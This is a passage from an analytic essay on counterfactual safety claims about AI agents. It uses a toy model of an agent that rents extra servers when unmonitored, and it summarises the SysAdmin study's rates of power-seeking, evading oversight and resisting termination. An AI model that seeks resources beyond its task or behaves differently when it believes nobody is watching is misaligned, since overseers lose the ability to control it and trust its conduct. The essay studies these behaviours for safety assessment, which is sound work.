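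But suppose one driver in ten always goes to restaurant 3, and the others go to restaurant 1 eight times in nine and to restaurant 2 otherwise. This produces the same 80, 10 and 10%. If all the drivers must avoid restaurant 1, nine in ten go to restaurant 2. The percentages don't determine what would happen, which depends on how each driver chooses between the remaining restaurants. Without this information, Pearl gives only an interval for the probability of good food, bounded by the probabilities at restaurants 2 and 3.

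If an assessor assigns a probability of 1/2 to the server agent's disposition, the answer for "if it had had permission, monitored or not" is an interval from 0 (monitored) to 1/2 (unmonitored). Rosella and Sprenger (2023), in *Causal Modeling Semantics for Counterfactuals with Disjunctive Antecedents*, instead propose a single figure, a weighted average over the different ways of making the antecedent true. With weights of 9/10 for the monitored case and 1/10 for the unmonitored one, the average is 1/20.

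An average is reasonable when something unrelated to the agent determines the route. If the agent can influence the route, it is in the position of Pearl's taxi driver, and an agent disposed to rent extra servers has reason to prefer the unmonitored route. In that case, a safety claim should use the upper end of the interval.

### An antecedent in practice

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put language models in a situation where they really were able to take more than they needed. Each model administered an isolated Linux machine. The researchers told it about its root permissions (full control of the machine), its tasks and its resources. It worked through ten tasks in a single conversation, with up to 25 turns for each. The researchers chose tasks that a model could complete without seeking power but where extra power might look useful. For example, a model configuring remote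 logins could also add its own key to keep its access.

The researchers varied two parts of the instructions: a threat to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests, and a notice that people would review its work for shortcuts. They ran seven models ten times under each of the four combinations, for a total of 2,800 tasks. A language model judge flagged 51 tasks for power-seeking, which included acquiring resources, evading oversight and resisting termination beyond what the task required. Human reviewers upheld 40 of these, or 1.4% of all tasks. After correction for the judge's errors, estimates for individual models ranged from 0 to 5.56%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest estimate. It often went on to tasks it had not yet been assigned, and the researchers attributed some of this to hallucination.

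The judge flagged 14 of 700 tasks with neither addition to the instructions, 7 with the threat alone, 15 with the notice alone and 15 with both. The models had the same permissions throughout, so these comparisons don't show how ability affects behavior. In Carlsmith's terms, the researchers varied the incentives and kept most of the options fixed.

They also ran a positive control, telling Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges and to persist when told to stop. The judge flagged all 40 runs. This nearly tests the conditional in the analysis of ability, whether the model would do it if it tried, and it makes the low rates elsewhere more informative. But it covers only one of the seven models. For the others, a low rate could partly reflect a lack of skill. GPT-5-mini, for example, completed only 20% of its tasks under one condition.

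The 1.4% figure also depends on what the researchers counted. They told the judge to ignore unnecessary use of administrator privileges where this was standard practice. They checked only a sample of the unflagged tasks, found no power-seeking there, and assumed the same of all 2,749. They acknowledge that ten short tasks may be too few for an agent to benefit from accumulating power.

### Writing the antecedent out

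*SysAdmin* answers most of the questions that "able to" leaves open, and the same questions apply to the server agent.

| What to state | Server agent | *SysAdmin* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the system can use | Permission to rent servers | Root permissions on one Linux machine |
| What it knows | That it has permission, and whether staff are watching | Its permissions, tasks and resources |
| Who could stop it | Staff, or nobody | The prompt mentions reviewers in half the runs |
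| How long the ability lasts | The whole run | Ten tasks of up to 25 turns |
| Chance of success if it tries | 1 if nobody blocks it | Tested for one model, by instructing it to seek power |
| What stays the same | The network and the disposition G | Each model's weights |

A full antecedent puts these answers into one sentence, with a separate sentence for each route to the ability. It should also name the change that supplies the ability, because the agent could have come by it in different ways. A general form is:

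*If [named change] had made [system] able to acquire [resources] with [chance of success] from [start] to [end], and it had known [facts about its situation], while [safeguards] were [on or off] and [everything else to hold fixed] stayed the same, then ...*

For the restricted run, one version reads: "If an engineer had edited the permissions file so that the agent could rent any server it asked for throughout the run, and the agent had known this and known that nobody was monitoring it, then with its network and task unchanged, it would not have rented extra servers." This claim is false because Y is 1. It would be true if the conditions were changed so that staff kept watching and the agent knew it.

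## Backtracking readings: whether the causes of the ability change too

The phrase "if an engineer had edited the permissions file" specifies how the agent got permission. Most safety claims don't specify this, so a reader who sees only "if the agent had had permission" may wonder how that could have happened. In the server model, agents ordinarily get permission when the developer chooses a trusted deployment. A reader who assumes this happened has changed the past as well as the permission, and may reach the opposite verdict.

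Lewis discussed such reasoning in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, using an example from the philosopher P. B. Downing. Jim and Jack quarreled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, it seems Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask for help after such a quarrel. If he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would be his usual generous self. So if Jim asked for help, Jack would help him.

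Lewis thought that either conclusion could be true, depending on the context, because counterfactuals are vague. We can say that if Caesar had been in command in Korea, he would have used the atom bomb, or that he would have used catapults, but not both together. By default, Lewis argued, we keep the past as it was and suppose that Jim somehow overcame his pride. When someone offers a backtracking argument, cooperative listeners switch to an interpretation under which it could be right, but they soon switch back. For example, Jim seems to lose nothing by being too proud to ask, since Jack would refuse, and this judgment assumes that the quarrel would still have happened. Lewis also noticed that backtracking tends to come with special wording, such as "there would *have to have been* no quarrel."

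Lewis also had a theoretical reason for setting backtracking readings aside. He analyzed causation as a chain of counterfactual dependence, so if yesterday's quarrel depended on what Jim does today, effects could come before their causes. This is a good reason to keep backtracking out of a theory of causation, but it doesn't make backtracking claims false. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite several philosophers who now defend such claims. They also cite Julian Reiss's argument that historians backtrack, because they look for likely earlier conditions that could have led to an event rather than supposing that a miracle produced it.

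### Keeping the developer's rules

A backtracking reading of the server model keeps every equation and changes only the background variables. In the resulting world, which is the one without a miracle in the comparison of closest worlds, U is 1, the deployment is trusted, nobody is watching, and the agent rents extra servers. So "if the agent had had permission, it would not have rented extra servers" is false on this reading, although it is true under do(A=1).

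Backtracking can also give the less alarming answer. Suppose the developer restricts an agent only when a test flags it, and the test flags exactly the agents with the disposition. Let F be 1 when the test flags the agent. Then F = G and D = 1 − F. In the actual run, G is 1, so the test flags the agent and the developer restricts it. The agent would have had permission only if the test had not flagged it, which requires G to have been 0. Then Y is 1 × 1 × 0 = 0, and the reassuring claim is true.

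This answer doesn't help the developer, just as Jack's generosity doesn't help Jim. It describes an agent that passed the test and would be safe, but this agent failed. If the developer overrode the test and trusted this agent, do(D=1), then G would still be 1, M would be 0, and Y would be 1. Vandenburgh describes a central banker who makes the same mistake. The banker reasons that if the bank lowered interest rates, the economy would be in the condition it is usually in when the bank lowers rates, so output and prices would rise. But lowering rates doesn't put the economy in that condition. Similarly, the fact that the developer would only give permission to a safe agent is no reason to give this agent permission.

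Backtracking claims have a practical advantage in that we can evaluate them with less knowledge of causes. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that two models give the same backtracking answers whenever their equations have the same solutions for every setting of the background variables. In the original server model, the solutions are A = U, M = 1 − U and Y = UG. They stay the same if we replace M = 1 − D with M = 1 − A, or drop monitoring from the last equation and write Y = AG. Either change reverses the verdict under do(A=1), and the developer can't rule out either one from the logs, but neither affects the backtracking verdict.

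### Weighing the possible pasts

When several different pasts would have led to the antecedent, we need some way to choose among them or weigh them. Von Kügelgen and colleagues do this with a *backtracking conditional*, written P_B(u\* | u). It gives the probability of each alternative background setting u\*, given that the actual setting is u. For evidence e about what happened, the probability that Y would have been y if A had been a is

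P_B(Y\*=y | A\*=a, e) = [Σ P(u | e) · P_B(u\* | u) · 1[A(u\*)=a] · 1[Y(u\*)=y]] / [Σ P(u | e) · P_B(u\* | u) · 1[A(u\*)=a]]

Both sums run over all pairs of an actual setting u and an alternative setting u\*, and the 1[...] factors work as they do in Pearl's formula. Keeping the equations the same throughout, we infer the actual setting from the evidence, spread probability over the alternatives to it, discard the alternatives in which the antecedent is false, and calculate what share of the remaining probability falls on alternatives in which the consequent is true.

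Suppose we know that U is 0 and G is 1 in the restricted run. Suppose also that U would have been different with probability 0.1 and G with probability 0.2, independently of each other. These two probabilities are invented.

| U\* | G\* | Probability | A | M | Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
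| 1 | 0 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last two rows give the agent permission, so the probability that it would have rented extra servers is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.02) = 0.8. The 0.1 probability of a trusted deployment cancels out, so its size doesn't affect the result as long as it is above zero. The result depends on how far we let the disposition vary, and if we hold it fixed, the probability returns to 1.

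The choice of P_B can also decide which earlier cause changes. In the earlier example where S is R plus noise and T is the sum of R, S and more noise, Pearl's procedure gave T = 3 if S had been 3 instead of 2. With backtracking, either R or the noise in S has to account for the extra unit. If the noise accounts for all of it, T is again 3. If R accounts for all of it, T is 4, because R also affects T directly. Von Kügelgen and colleagues use normal distributions centered on the actual values, and the average value of T is then

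3 + r / (1 + r)

where r is the variance that P_B assigns to R's background variable divided by the variance it assigns to the noise in S. If the two are equally free to change, r is 1 and the average is 3.5.

They describe P_B as a measure of similarity between worlds and leave the choice of P_B to the modeler. They suggest that the actual setting should usually be the most probable alternative to itself, but they also allow the opposite extreme, in which P_B ignores what actually happened and uses the prior probabilities. In that case, the question about the agent becomes how often agents with permission rent extra servers. This is a question about observed frequencies, on the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder.

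The philosopher Eric Hiddleston had proposed a simpler rule in 2005. He kept the causal laws and considered only changes that are, in a phrase Vandenburgh quotes, "as minor and as late as is lawfully possible." In Hiddleston's example, someone lights the fuse of a ceremonial cannon. The cannon then has a 95% chance of exploding, and the explosion produces a flash and a bang. Under this rule, if there had been no flash, there would have been no explosion and no bang, but the fuse would still have been lit, because the laws allow a lit fuse to fail.

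In the server model, this rule is very sensitive to small probabilities. If permission always follows the deployment decision, the latest lawful change is to the decision, and the agent rents. But suppose one restricted deployment in a thousand gives the agent permission by mistake. The latest lawful change is then the mistake, so staff are still watching and the agent doesn't rent. The rule gives this answer even if trusted deployments are far more common than mistakes. With P_B, we can instead weigh the two possibilities by their probabilities.

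Some antecedents can't arise from any past that obeys the model's equations. In the server model, "if the agent had had permission with staff watching" requires D to be both 1 and 0, so backtracking gives no answer. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest giving each equation a switch that can override it with a constant. Flipping a switch is then another way the past could differ, with its own probability. Suppose a different deployment decision has probability a, an override of the permission has probability b, and the two never happen together. If the disposition stays the same, the probability that the agent would have rented extra servers is a / (a + b). Pearl's procedure sets a to 0, and pure backtracking sets b to 0.

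### What people do when asked

Psychologists have mostly studied backtracking with systems structured like a firing squad. A captain gives an order, two riflemen fire, and the prisoner dies. Either shot alone would have killed him. If the left rifleman had not fired, would the prisoner have lived? Under Pearl's procedure, the captain still gives the order, the right rifleman still fires, and the prisoner dies. On a backtracking reading, the captain gave no order, so neither rifleman fired and the prisoner lived.

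Steven Sloman and David Lagnado (2005) told participants about four events linked in this way and said that the last one had definitely occurred. They then asked what would have happened if one of the two middle events had not occurred. *Back on track* (Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado, 2013) reports that 80% said the last event would still have occurred and 79% said the first would have. With more concrete stories, the figures were 78% and 81%. So about four in five participants gave the answer to each question that Pearl's procedure predicts.

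Lance Rips (2010) asked people about imaginary machines, including whether an earlier part would have been working if a later one had not. Participants often backtracked. In a later study, Rips and Brian Edwards found less backtracking when they said that a part had "failed" than when they said it had "not operated", and less when the links between parts usually worked than when they always did. Someone who reads that the agent's permission control "failed" will therefore probably imagine a local fault, with the deployment still restricted and staff still watching.

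Gerstenberg and colleagues suspected that the order of the questions explained much of the disagreement. Sloman and Lagnado had asked about the last event before the first, whereas participants in Rips and Edwards's study could choose their own order and mostly worked forward from the first part. Gerstenberg and colleagues repeated the Rips and Edwards study with 40 people and got very similar results. For a machine that needed both middle parts, 24 people gave the full backtracking pattern, and 8 gave the pattern that Pearl's procedure predicts.

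They then assigned 320 people to one of the two orders. Each person saw a single machine and could not go back to change an answer.

| First question | Participants | Backtracking pattern | Pearl's pattern | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About the first part | 160 | 36 | 42 | 82 |
| About the last part | 160 | 15 | 68 | 77 |

People who had to think about the cause first were more than twice as likely to backtrack consistently. But about half the participants fit neither theory, which suggests that many worked through the machine one part at a time.

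Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp extended Pearl's account to cover both the Sloman and Lagnado results and those of Rips, and published a full version in 2015. In their model, each background variable either keeps its actual value, with probability s, or gets a new value drawn from its prior distribution. In the notation above,

P_B(u\* | u) = s · 1[u\* = u] + (1 − s) · P(u\*)

for each variable. If G has a prior probability of 1/2 and s is 0.6, for example, G changes with probability 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.2, the figure used for the restricted run. Von Kügelgen and colleagues find the formula restrictive, because a new value takes no account of how close it is to the old one. Lucas and Kemp's model also lets people treat the antecedent either as an intervention or as something they have observed.

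Their model doesn't explain why the order of the questions matters. Navarre, Quillien and colleagues, in *Explaining order effects in counterfactual reasoning* (2026), added the assumption that people tend to treat their earlier answers as settled facts about the imagined case. They fitted four models to the data from the 320 participants and tested each on conditions they had left out of the fitting.

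| Model | Average prediction error (lower is better) |
| --- | --- |
| Backtracking, keeping earlier answers | 64.6 |
| Interventions, keeping earlier answers | 72.2 |
| Backtracking, each question separate | 75.4 |
| Interventions, each question separate | 77.2 |
| Random answers | 83.2 |

In the best model, people keep each earlier answer with probability 0.66. They backtrack every time, but often only as far as a hidden fault, such as a rifleman who ignored the order. Someone who imagines a hidden fault gives the same answers as someone who imagines an intervention, so the data support the claim about backtracking less directly than they support the effect of earlier answers. The model also gives one link only a 59% chance of working, although Gerstenberg and colleagues meant their machines to be fully reliable.

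These experiments concern how people understand counterfactuals, so they can't establish which reading an assessor should use. They do suggest that readers of a safety report will disagree about what an unexplained "if it had had permission" means, and that the preceding paragraph can influence their interpretation. Readers will probably backtrack more if the report has just discussed how the developer chooses deployments than if it goes straight to the agent's behavior.

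### Training scale as a common cause

Further training can change a model's disposition along with its skills. To represent this, let T now stand for training scale (0: today's scale, 1: a much larger one), and let C be 1 when the model is capable of acquiring resources. Suppose the model has permission and nobody is monitoring it. The equations are

C = T

G = T

Y = CG

G was a background variable in the server model, but here it has an equation, because training produces it.

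| Case | T | C | G | Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today's model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only capability changes, do(C=1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Backtracking to larger training | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The claim "If the model were capable of acquiring resources, it would not acquire them" is true if only the model's capability changes and false if the capability comes from a larger training run, even though the change in capability is the same in both cases. The second reading is the backtracking one, and it describes a successor produced by a different training run rather than the model with today's weights.

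People readily make this switch without noticing. Han, Jiménez-Leal and Sloman (2014), in *Conditions for Backtracking with Counterfactual Conditionals*, propose that people backtrack when they need to do so to make a claim true. They described a device in which part A turns on parts B and C, with all three currently off. They then told 37 students, "If B were operating, then C would be operating." About 68% concluded that A would be operating too. In another version of the device, B could also turn on C directly, so there was less need to suppose that A was on. Only 36% of a second group of 36 students drew the same conclusion. By analogy, someone who hears "if the model were more capable, it would have goals of its own" will probably imagine a larger training run, even if the speaker never mentions one.

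A graph of capability and worrying goals rising together across successive models doesn't show which of the two readings applies to today's weights. Scale may produce both, as in the equations above, or capability itself may produce the goals, for instance because a model that can plan further ahead finds more uses for money. In the second case, the equation for G would be G = C. Both causal models have the solution C = G = T, so they fit the same graph and give the same backtracking answers. But under do(C=1), G is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Finding out which is right requires making an AI model more capable without training it at a larger scale and checking whether its disposition changes.

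The equation G = T is also an assumption, and the relation could instead be inverse. If larger training runs came with better methods for instilling good conduct, the equation might be G = 1 − T. Today's model would then have the disposition but lack the capability, so making it more capable would be dangerous even though the successor would be safe. An assessor who always chose the backtracking reading because it seemed more cautious would miss this danger.

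### Which decision needs which reading

A developer deciding whether to give today's model better tools, longer runs or access to a cloud account needs the claim about today's weights. So does a company about to publish a model's weights that wants to know what others could do with them by adding tools. In both cases training has already happened, so the relevant change is do(C=1), with T left at 0. Further training of the same weights is a harder case, because it could change G as well.

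Deciding whether to train a larger successor requires the claim about T=1. Evidence that today's model would behave well with better tools doesn't support that claim unless there is reason to think the disposition will survive the larger training run. Anyone who applies a safety case's conclusion to the next model therefore has to argue separately that the disposition will survive.

Even for a successor, the developer should set T directly, with do(T=1), rather than backtrack further. Both approaches give the same result in this model because T has no causes in it. But suppose the company trains at a larger scale only after its alignment research has gone well. If we keep backtracking, "if we trained a larger model" implies that the research went well and therefore that the larger model is safe. This repeats the central banker's mistake, because a company thinking of going ahead without that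 research needs to know what would happen if it trained the larger model anyway.

Backtracking is the right tool for diagnosis. An outside evaluator who finds that a model with an unknown training history is surprisingly capable should infer that it probably came from a larger training run, and revise any estimate of its disposition accordingly. A model can reason the same way about its own situation, and may conclude that an unexpected opportunity is a test. Investigators can also usefully work backward from an outcome that didn't happen. In the restricted run, extra renting would have required both U and G to be 1, and G was already 1, so the deployment decision was the only background condition that would have had to be different.

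## Why experiments do not settle claims about a single case

The diagnosis of the restricted run relied on knowing that G was 1 in that run. An assessor who doesn't know this can experiment, for instance by granting permission in randomly chosen runs and comparing them with the rest. Such an experiment shows how often the agent would do something, but it usually can't show what would have happened in one particular run, even with more runs.

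### Rates and single runs

| Claim | Rung | Can engineers create the antecedent now? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With permission, the agent attempts to rent extra servers in 30% of runs | Second | Yes |
| This run had no permission and contained no attempt, but with permission it would have contained one | Third | Yes |
| The agent made no attempt in this run because it lacked permission | Third | Yes |
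| If the agent had the skill to break into a cloud provider, it would do so in fewer than 1% of runs | Second | No |

An experimenter can test the claim about 30% of runs directly by granting permission in many runs and counting the attempts. A claim belongs on the third rung when it uses the outcome of a run as evidence about how that same run would have gone otherwise. The words "would have" don't put it there by themselves. For example, "If all of last month's runs had had permission, about 30% would have contained an attempt" is about a rate, so an experiment on similar runs can test it.

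On a simple reading, "it made no attempt because it lacked permission" means that the agent lacked permission, made no attempt, and would have made one with permission. Anyone who makes this claim therefore needs evidence for the counterfactual in the row above.

The claim about breaking into a cloud provider concerns a rate that nobody can measure until an agent has the skill. Progress in AI may remove that obstacle, but the difficulty with the claim about the single run remains, even though making that claim's antecedent true takes only an edit to a permissions file.

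### Four response types

Suppose the agent sometimes orders extra servers without permission, and the provider refuses the order. As in the discussion of trying, let T be 1 when the agent makes an attempt. Engineers flip a coin to decide which runs get permission, and they find attempts in 30% of runs with permission and 20% without. These figures are invented, and we can treat them as exact, as if the engineers had done millions of runs.

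Each run has a response type, which specifies the outcome it would have under each value of A. With two values of A and two possible outcomes, there are four types. Let q be the share of runs that would contain an attempt under both values of A. Given the two measured rates, q determines the other three shares.

| Response type | Without permission | With permission | Share of runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
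| Always | Attempt | Attempt | q |
| Only with permission | No attempt | Attempt | 0.3 − q |
| Only without permission | Attempt | No attempt | 0.2 − q |
| Never | No attempt | No attempt | 0.5 + q |

No share can be negative, so q lies between 0 and 0.2. The experiment can't narrow this further, because each run shows only one of its two outcomes.

Now take the runs that lacked permission and contained no attempt. They belong to the "only with permission" and "never" types, which together make up 0.8 of all runs. Because a coin decided who got permission, the types are equally common with and without it. The share of these quiet runs that would have contained an attempt with permission is therefore

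(0.3 − q) / 0.8

which is 37.5% when q is 0 and 12.5% when q is 0.2. Out of 1,000 runs without permission, 800 are quiet, and somewhere between 100 and 300 of those would have gone otherwise. This range is not a margin of error, since we have already assumed that the measured rates are exact.

### Two models that fit every experiment

We can write a structural causal model for each end of the range. In both models, a coin flip sets A, and a background variable V is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Permission makes the agent slightly more willing to attempt the same thing in the threshold model, while in the reversal model it changes which runs contain an attempt.

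| | Threshold model | Reversal model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempt with permission | When V is below 0.3 | When V is below 0.3 |
| Attempt without permission | When V is below 0.2 | When V is 0.8 or more |
| Share "always" | 0.2 | 0 |
| Share "only with permission" | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Share "only without permission" | 0 | 0.2 |
| Share "never" | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Quiet runs without permission that would have contained an attempt | 12.5% | 37.5% |

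Both models predict an attempt in 30% of runs with permission and 20% without. Their predictions also match for the logs and for every other experiment on A and T, so no such data can favor one model over the other. But they differ on what permission would have changed in individual runs. Of every 1,000 runs without permission, 200 contain an attempt and 800 do not. In the threshold model, with permission, all of those 200 runs would still have contained an attempt, and so would 100 of the other 800. In the reversal model, none of the 200 would have contained an attempt, but 300 of the other 800 would have.

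Giving the quiet run a probability of 30%, the rate for runs with permission, assumes that what a run does without permission carries no information about what it would do with permission. Under that assumption, q is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and the share is 0.24 / 0.8 = 30%, which is within the range. The experimental results do not support this assumption over the other two.

An experiment that finds no effect can be just as uninformative about single cases. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) describes a model in which the outcome has probability 1/2 whatever the experimenter does. In half the cases the outcome would occur only with the treatment, and in the other half only without it, so the treatment decides the outcome every time. Similarly, if an agent attempted an action in half its runs with permission and in half its runs without it, an assessor could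 not rule out that permission affected individual runs.

### Ruling out one type

The range narrows to a single value if permission never prevents an attempt, an assumption called monotonicity. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013; first published in 2000) defines monotonicity for a binary cause and effect to mean that changing the cause from false to true never changes the effect from true to false. Epidemiologists call it "no prevention" when the cause is a risk factor and the effect is a disease.

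Under monotonicity, no run is of the "only without permission" type, so 0.2 − q = 0 and q = 0.2. The share of quiet runs that would have contained an attempt is then 0.1 / 0.8 = 12.5%.

For an AI agent the assumption is easy to doubt. An agent without permission might place an order to find out whether anyone enforces the restriction, and the same agent with permission might see no reason to order anything. If a fraction c of all runs are of this type, the answer becomes

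(0.1 + c) / 0.8

so each percentage point of such runs adds 1.25 points. If c is 2%, for example, the share is 15%. An assessor who can argue only that such runs are rare can still report a narrow range.

In this example, wrongly assuming monotonicity makes the agent look safer, because 12.5% is the bottom of the range. An assessor who wants a cautious figure should report 37.5% unless they have a separate argument against the "only without permission" type.

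### The general bounds

Let p be the rate of attempts with permission and r the rate without it. When permission is assigned at random, Tian and Pearl's bounds on the share of quiet runs that would have gone otherwise are

max(0, p − r) / (1 − r) ≤ share ≤ min(p, 1 − r) / (1 − r)

They call this share the probability of sufficiency because it measures how often adding the cause would have been enough to produce the effect. The bounds are sharp, meaning nobody can tighten them without further assumptions or data.

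These bounds can be good enough for a safety claim, because a low rate in the experiment limits how many single cases could have gone badly. If the agent made attempts in 1% of runs with permission and 20% of runs without it, then at most 0.01 / 0.8 = 1.25% of the runs that had no permission and no attempt would have contained an attempt if the agent had had permission.

The width of the range also depends on r, the rate at which the agent makes attempts without permission. As long as p lies between r and 1 − r, the width is r / (1 − r). When r is 20%, the width is 25 percentage points, and when r is 0.1%, it is about a tenth of a point. When r is zero, the range is a single value, p. This is the case in the original server model if we ask about completed rentals instead of attempts. The agent can't rent anything without permission, so every run without permission is quiet, and the experiment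 gives the exact share of those runs that would have contained a rental with permission.

A similar calculation applies when a run did contain an attempt and someone asks whether permission caused it. Among runs with permission and an attempt, the share that would have contained no attempt without permission is (0.3 − q) / 0.3, which lies between 1/3 and 1. Tian and Pearl call this the probability of necessity. With random assignment it is at least 1 − r/p, so it exceeds one half whenever the cause more than doubles the rate. They report that courts have often required such a doubling before holding someone responsible, and they consider this a conservative reading of "more probable than not". Here permission raises the rate by only half, so the experiment doesn't establish that permission probably caused a given attempt, though it may have caused all of them.

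### Adding the developer's logs

The range from 12.5% to 37.5% applies to runs that were denied permission by a coin flip. In ordinary use, the developer decides which runs get permission, and those decisions may depend on the task. Tian and Pearl also give bounds that combine an experiment with records of ordinary use.

Suppose the developer gives permission in half of all runs, and the logs show attempts in 20% of runs both with and without permission. From the logs alone, permission appears to have no effect. But the experiment shows that 30% of runs would contain an attempt if every run had permission. Only 20% of the runs that ordinarily get permission contain one, so the figure for the other half would have to be 40%. The developer has therefore been withholding permission from the runs where it would lead to the most attempts.

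For the quiet runs among these, the bounds are

[P(T₁=1) − P(T=1)] / P(A=0, T=0) ≤ share ≤ [P(T₁=1) − P(A=1, T=1)] / P(A=0, T=0)

where T₁ is the value of T under do(A=1), and the other probabilities come from the logs. (If a fraction comes out below 0 or above 1, we use 0 or 1 instead.) The numbers give

(0.3 − 0.2) / 0.4 = 25% and (0.3 − 0.1) / 0.4 = 50%

An assessor who applied the experimental range to these runs would therefore report figures that are too low. The calculation also requires the experiment and the logs to cover the same mix of tasks.

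Combining the experiment with the logs can sometimes refute monotonicity. If the logs had shown attempts in only 10% of runs with permission and 10% of runs without it, the overall rate would be lower than the 20% that the experiment found when permission was withheld from everyone. That would mean either that permission prevents some attempts or that the experiment and the logs cover different kinds of runs. Passing this check doesn't show that monotonicity is true, because when permission is assigned at random, the check requires only that p be at least r, and the reversal model passes it.

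Assessors can also narrow the range by measuring something that predicts the agent's behavior. Suppose a fifth of the tasks need heavy computing. On these tasks, the agent makes attempts in 90% of runs with permission and 80% of runs without it. On the remaining tasks, the rates are 15% and 5%. The overall rates are still 30% and 20%. Between 10% and 20% of runs on the heavy tasks are of the "only with permission" type, compared with between 10% and 15% on the others. Across all tasks, this type makes up between 10% and 16% of runs, so the range for the quiet runs is 12.5% to 20%. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) develops a general method of this sort, which rules out some of the possible answers by using whatever parts of the causal structure are known.

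### What "almost never" means

The problem extends beyond this example, as the causal hierarchy theorem, proved by Bareinboim and colleagues, shows. The theorem uses the idea of collapse. The third rung collapses to the second for a given model if every other model with the same modelled variables and the same answers to all second-rung questions also has the same answers to all third-rung questions. For such a model, experiments alone would be enough to answer every counterfactual question about those variables.

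Bareinboim and colleagues state the theorem by grouping models that agree on the whole third rung and representing each group as a point in a finite-dimensional space. The points where any rung collapses to a lower one form a set of Lebesgue measure zero, meaning roughly that the set has no volume. If we drew a model at random from any smooth distribution, the probability of a collapse would be zero.

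In the renting example, the shares of the four response types add up to 1, so each possible combination is a point in a tetrahedron with one type at each corner. An experiment fixes p and r, and the points that fit those values usually form a line segment. We can move along the segment by subtracting the same amount from "always" and "never" and adding that amount to each of the other two types, which turns the threshold model into the reversal model. The segment shrinks to a single point only if p or r is exactly 0 or 1. Those cases lie on four of the tetrahedron's six edges, so they take up none of its volume.

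"Almost never" therefore allows exceptions. In one from Bareinboim and colleagues, a fair coin sets X and Y always equals X, so experiments on that system determine every counterfactual about it. Such cases matter for software because engineers don't draw their designs at random, and they often write rules that hold without exception. For example, if a permission check always blocks unauthorized orders, the rate of completed rentals without permission is exactly zero.

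The theorem also doesn't establish how many third-rung questions experiments leave undetermined, or which ones. One such question is enough to prevent collapse, so experiments may still answer other third-rung questions about the same system. And the theorem applies only when no further assumptions are added to the data. Bareinboim and colleagues say explicitly that it isn't a general impossibility result, because much of the field consists of finding modest assumptions under which lower-rung data are enough.

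Ibeling and Icard prove a version that doesn't rely on volume. They call a hypothesis experimentally verifiable if some series of tests meets two conditions. When the hypothesis is false, the chance of accepting it stays below a fixed limit at every sample size. When it is true, the chance of accepting it approaches 1 as the data grow. They show that the sets of experimental results for which the third rung collapses form a "meager" set, made of countably many pieces that are each full of holes. Such a set contains no open region, and by their definition only open regions correspond to verifiable hypotheses, so experiments cannot verify that the third rung collapses.

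So no experiment can verify an assumption strong enough to justify arbitrary third-rung conclusions from experimental data. The assumption that the rate is exactly zero is an example. If the system makes no attempt in a million runs without permission, that is strong evidence that the rate is low, but the result fits a rate of one in a billion nearly as well as a rate of zero. The theorem rules out statistical verification, so an assessor who wants to say "exactly zero" needs another kind of evidence, such as the code that blocks the orders.

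### Assumptions that go further

Pearl's note *3 layer causal hierarchy* says that we can compute third-rung probabilities only if we have the structural equations or know some of their properties, such as monotonicity. A causal graph gives weaker information about the equations by showing which variables depend directly on which others.

*Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments* (Correa, Lee and Bareinboim, 2021) gives a procedure for determining whether a third-rung quantity is identifiable from a graph and a set of available experiments, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions fix it uniquely. For example, the effect of exercise on heart disease by routes other than cholesterol is identifiable, given a suitable graph and experiments on exercise. But a graph can't settle the claim about the quiet run, because the threshold model and the reversal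 model have the same graph, with a single arrow from permission to attempt.

Under stronger assumptions, the data can determine the answer to every third-rung question. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (Chen and Du, 2025) studies classes of models where this holds. In one class, each variable responds monotonically to its own background variable. A similar assumption would favor the threshold model, where a lower V never makes an attempt less likely, over the reversal model, where the effect of V changes direction with permission. Because the experiment fits both models, support for the assumption would have to come from knowledge of how the agent works.

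Even the correct model may not determine what would have happened in a single run. If the threshold model is right, one in eight quiet runs would have contained an attempt, so an assessor who can't observe V can only assign a 12.5% probability that this run would have contained one.

### Dawid's objection

The statistician Philip Dawid went further in *Causal Inference Without Counterfactuals* (2000), saying that nobody can ever observe counterfactuals or test the modeling assumptions people make about them. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) quote the passage in *Counterfactual Realizability*.

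The example gives this objection considerable support. An assessor who believes the threshold model and one who believes the reversal model expect the same results from every future experiment. If they care only about how many attempts the agent will make, they will also recommend the same policy on permissions. It is hard to see what either could gain by persuading the other.

But part of the third-rung claim is testable. The rates of 30% and 20% in the randomized experiment rule out the claim that half of the quiet runs would have contained an attempt, and they also rule out a figure of 5%. Only the choice among values inside the range is untestable. That choice matters to some people, such as an investigator who must decide whether the permission system deserves the credit for a quiet run.

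### Sampling from the third rung

Raghavan and Bareinboim argue instead that some third-rung quantities can be measured directly. They call a distribution realizable if some sequence of physical actions draws samples from it. They start from the experimental limit that each case can go through each causal mechanism only once. A patient who has taken a drug can't go back and not take it. Even if an antidote reversed the drug's effects, the patient might have developed a tolerance, so a second trial would in effect be on a new case.

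An ordinary randomized experiment replaces the natural value of a variable with a random one, so the natural value is lost. In *counterfactual randomization*, the experimenter changes the value that a later mechanism receives but leaves the natural value in place. This is possible in two kinds of situation.

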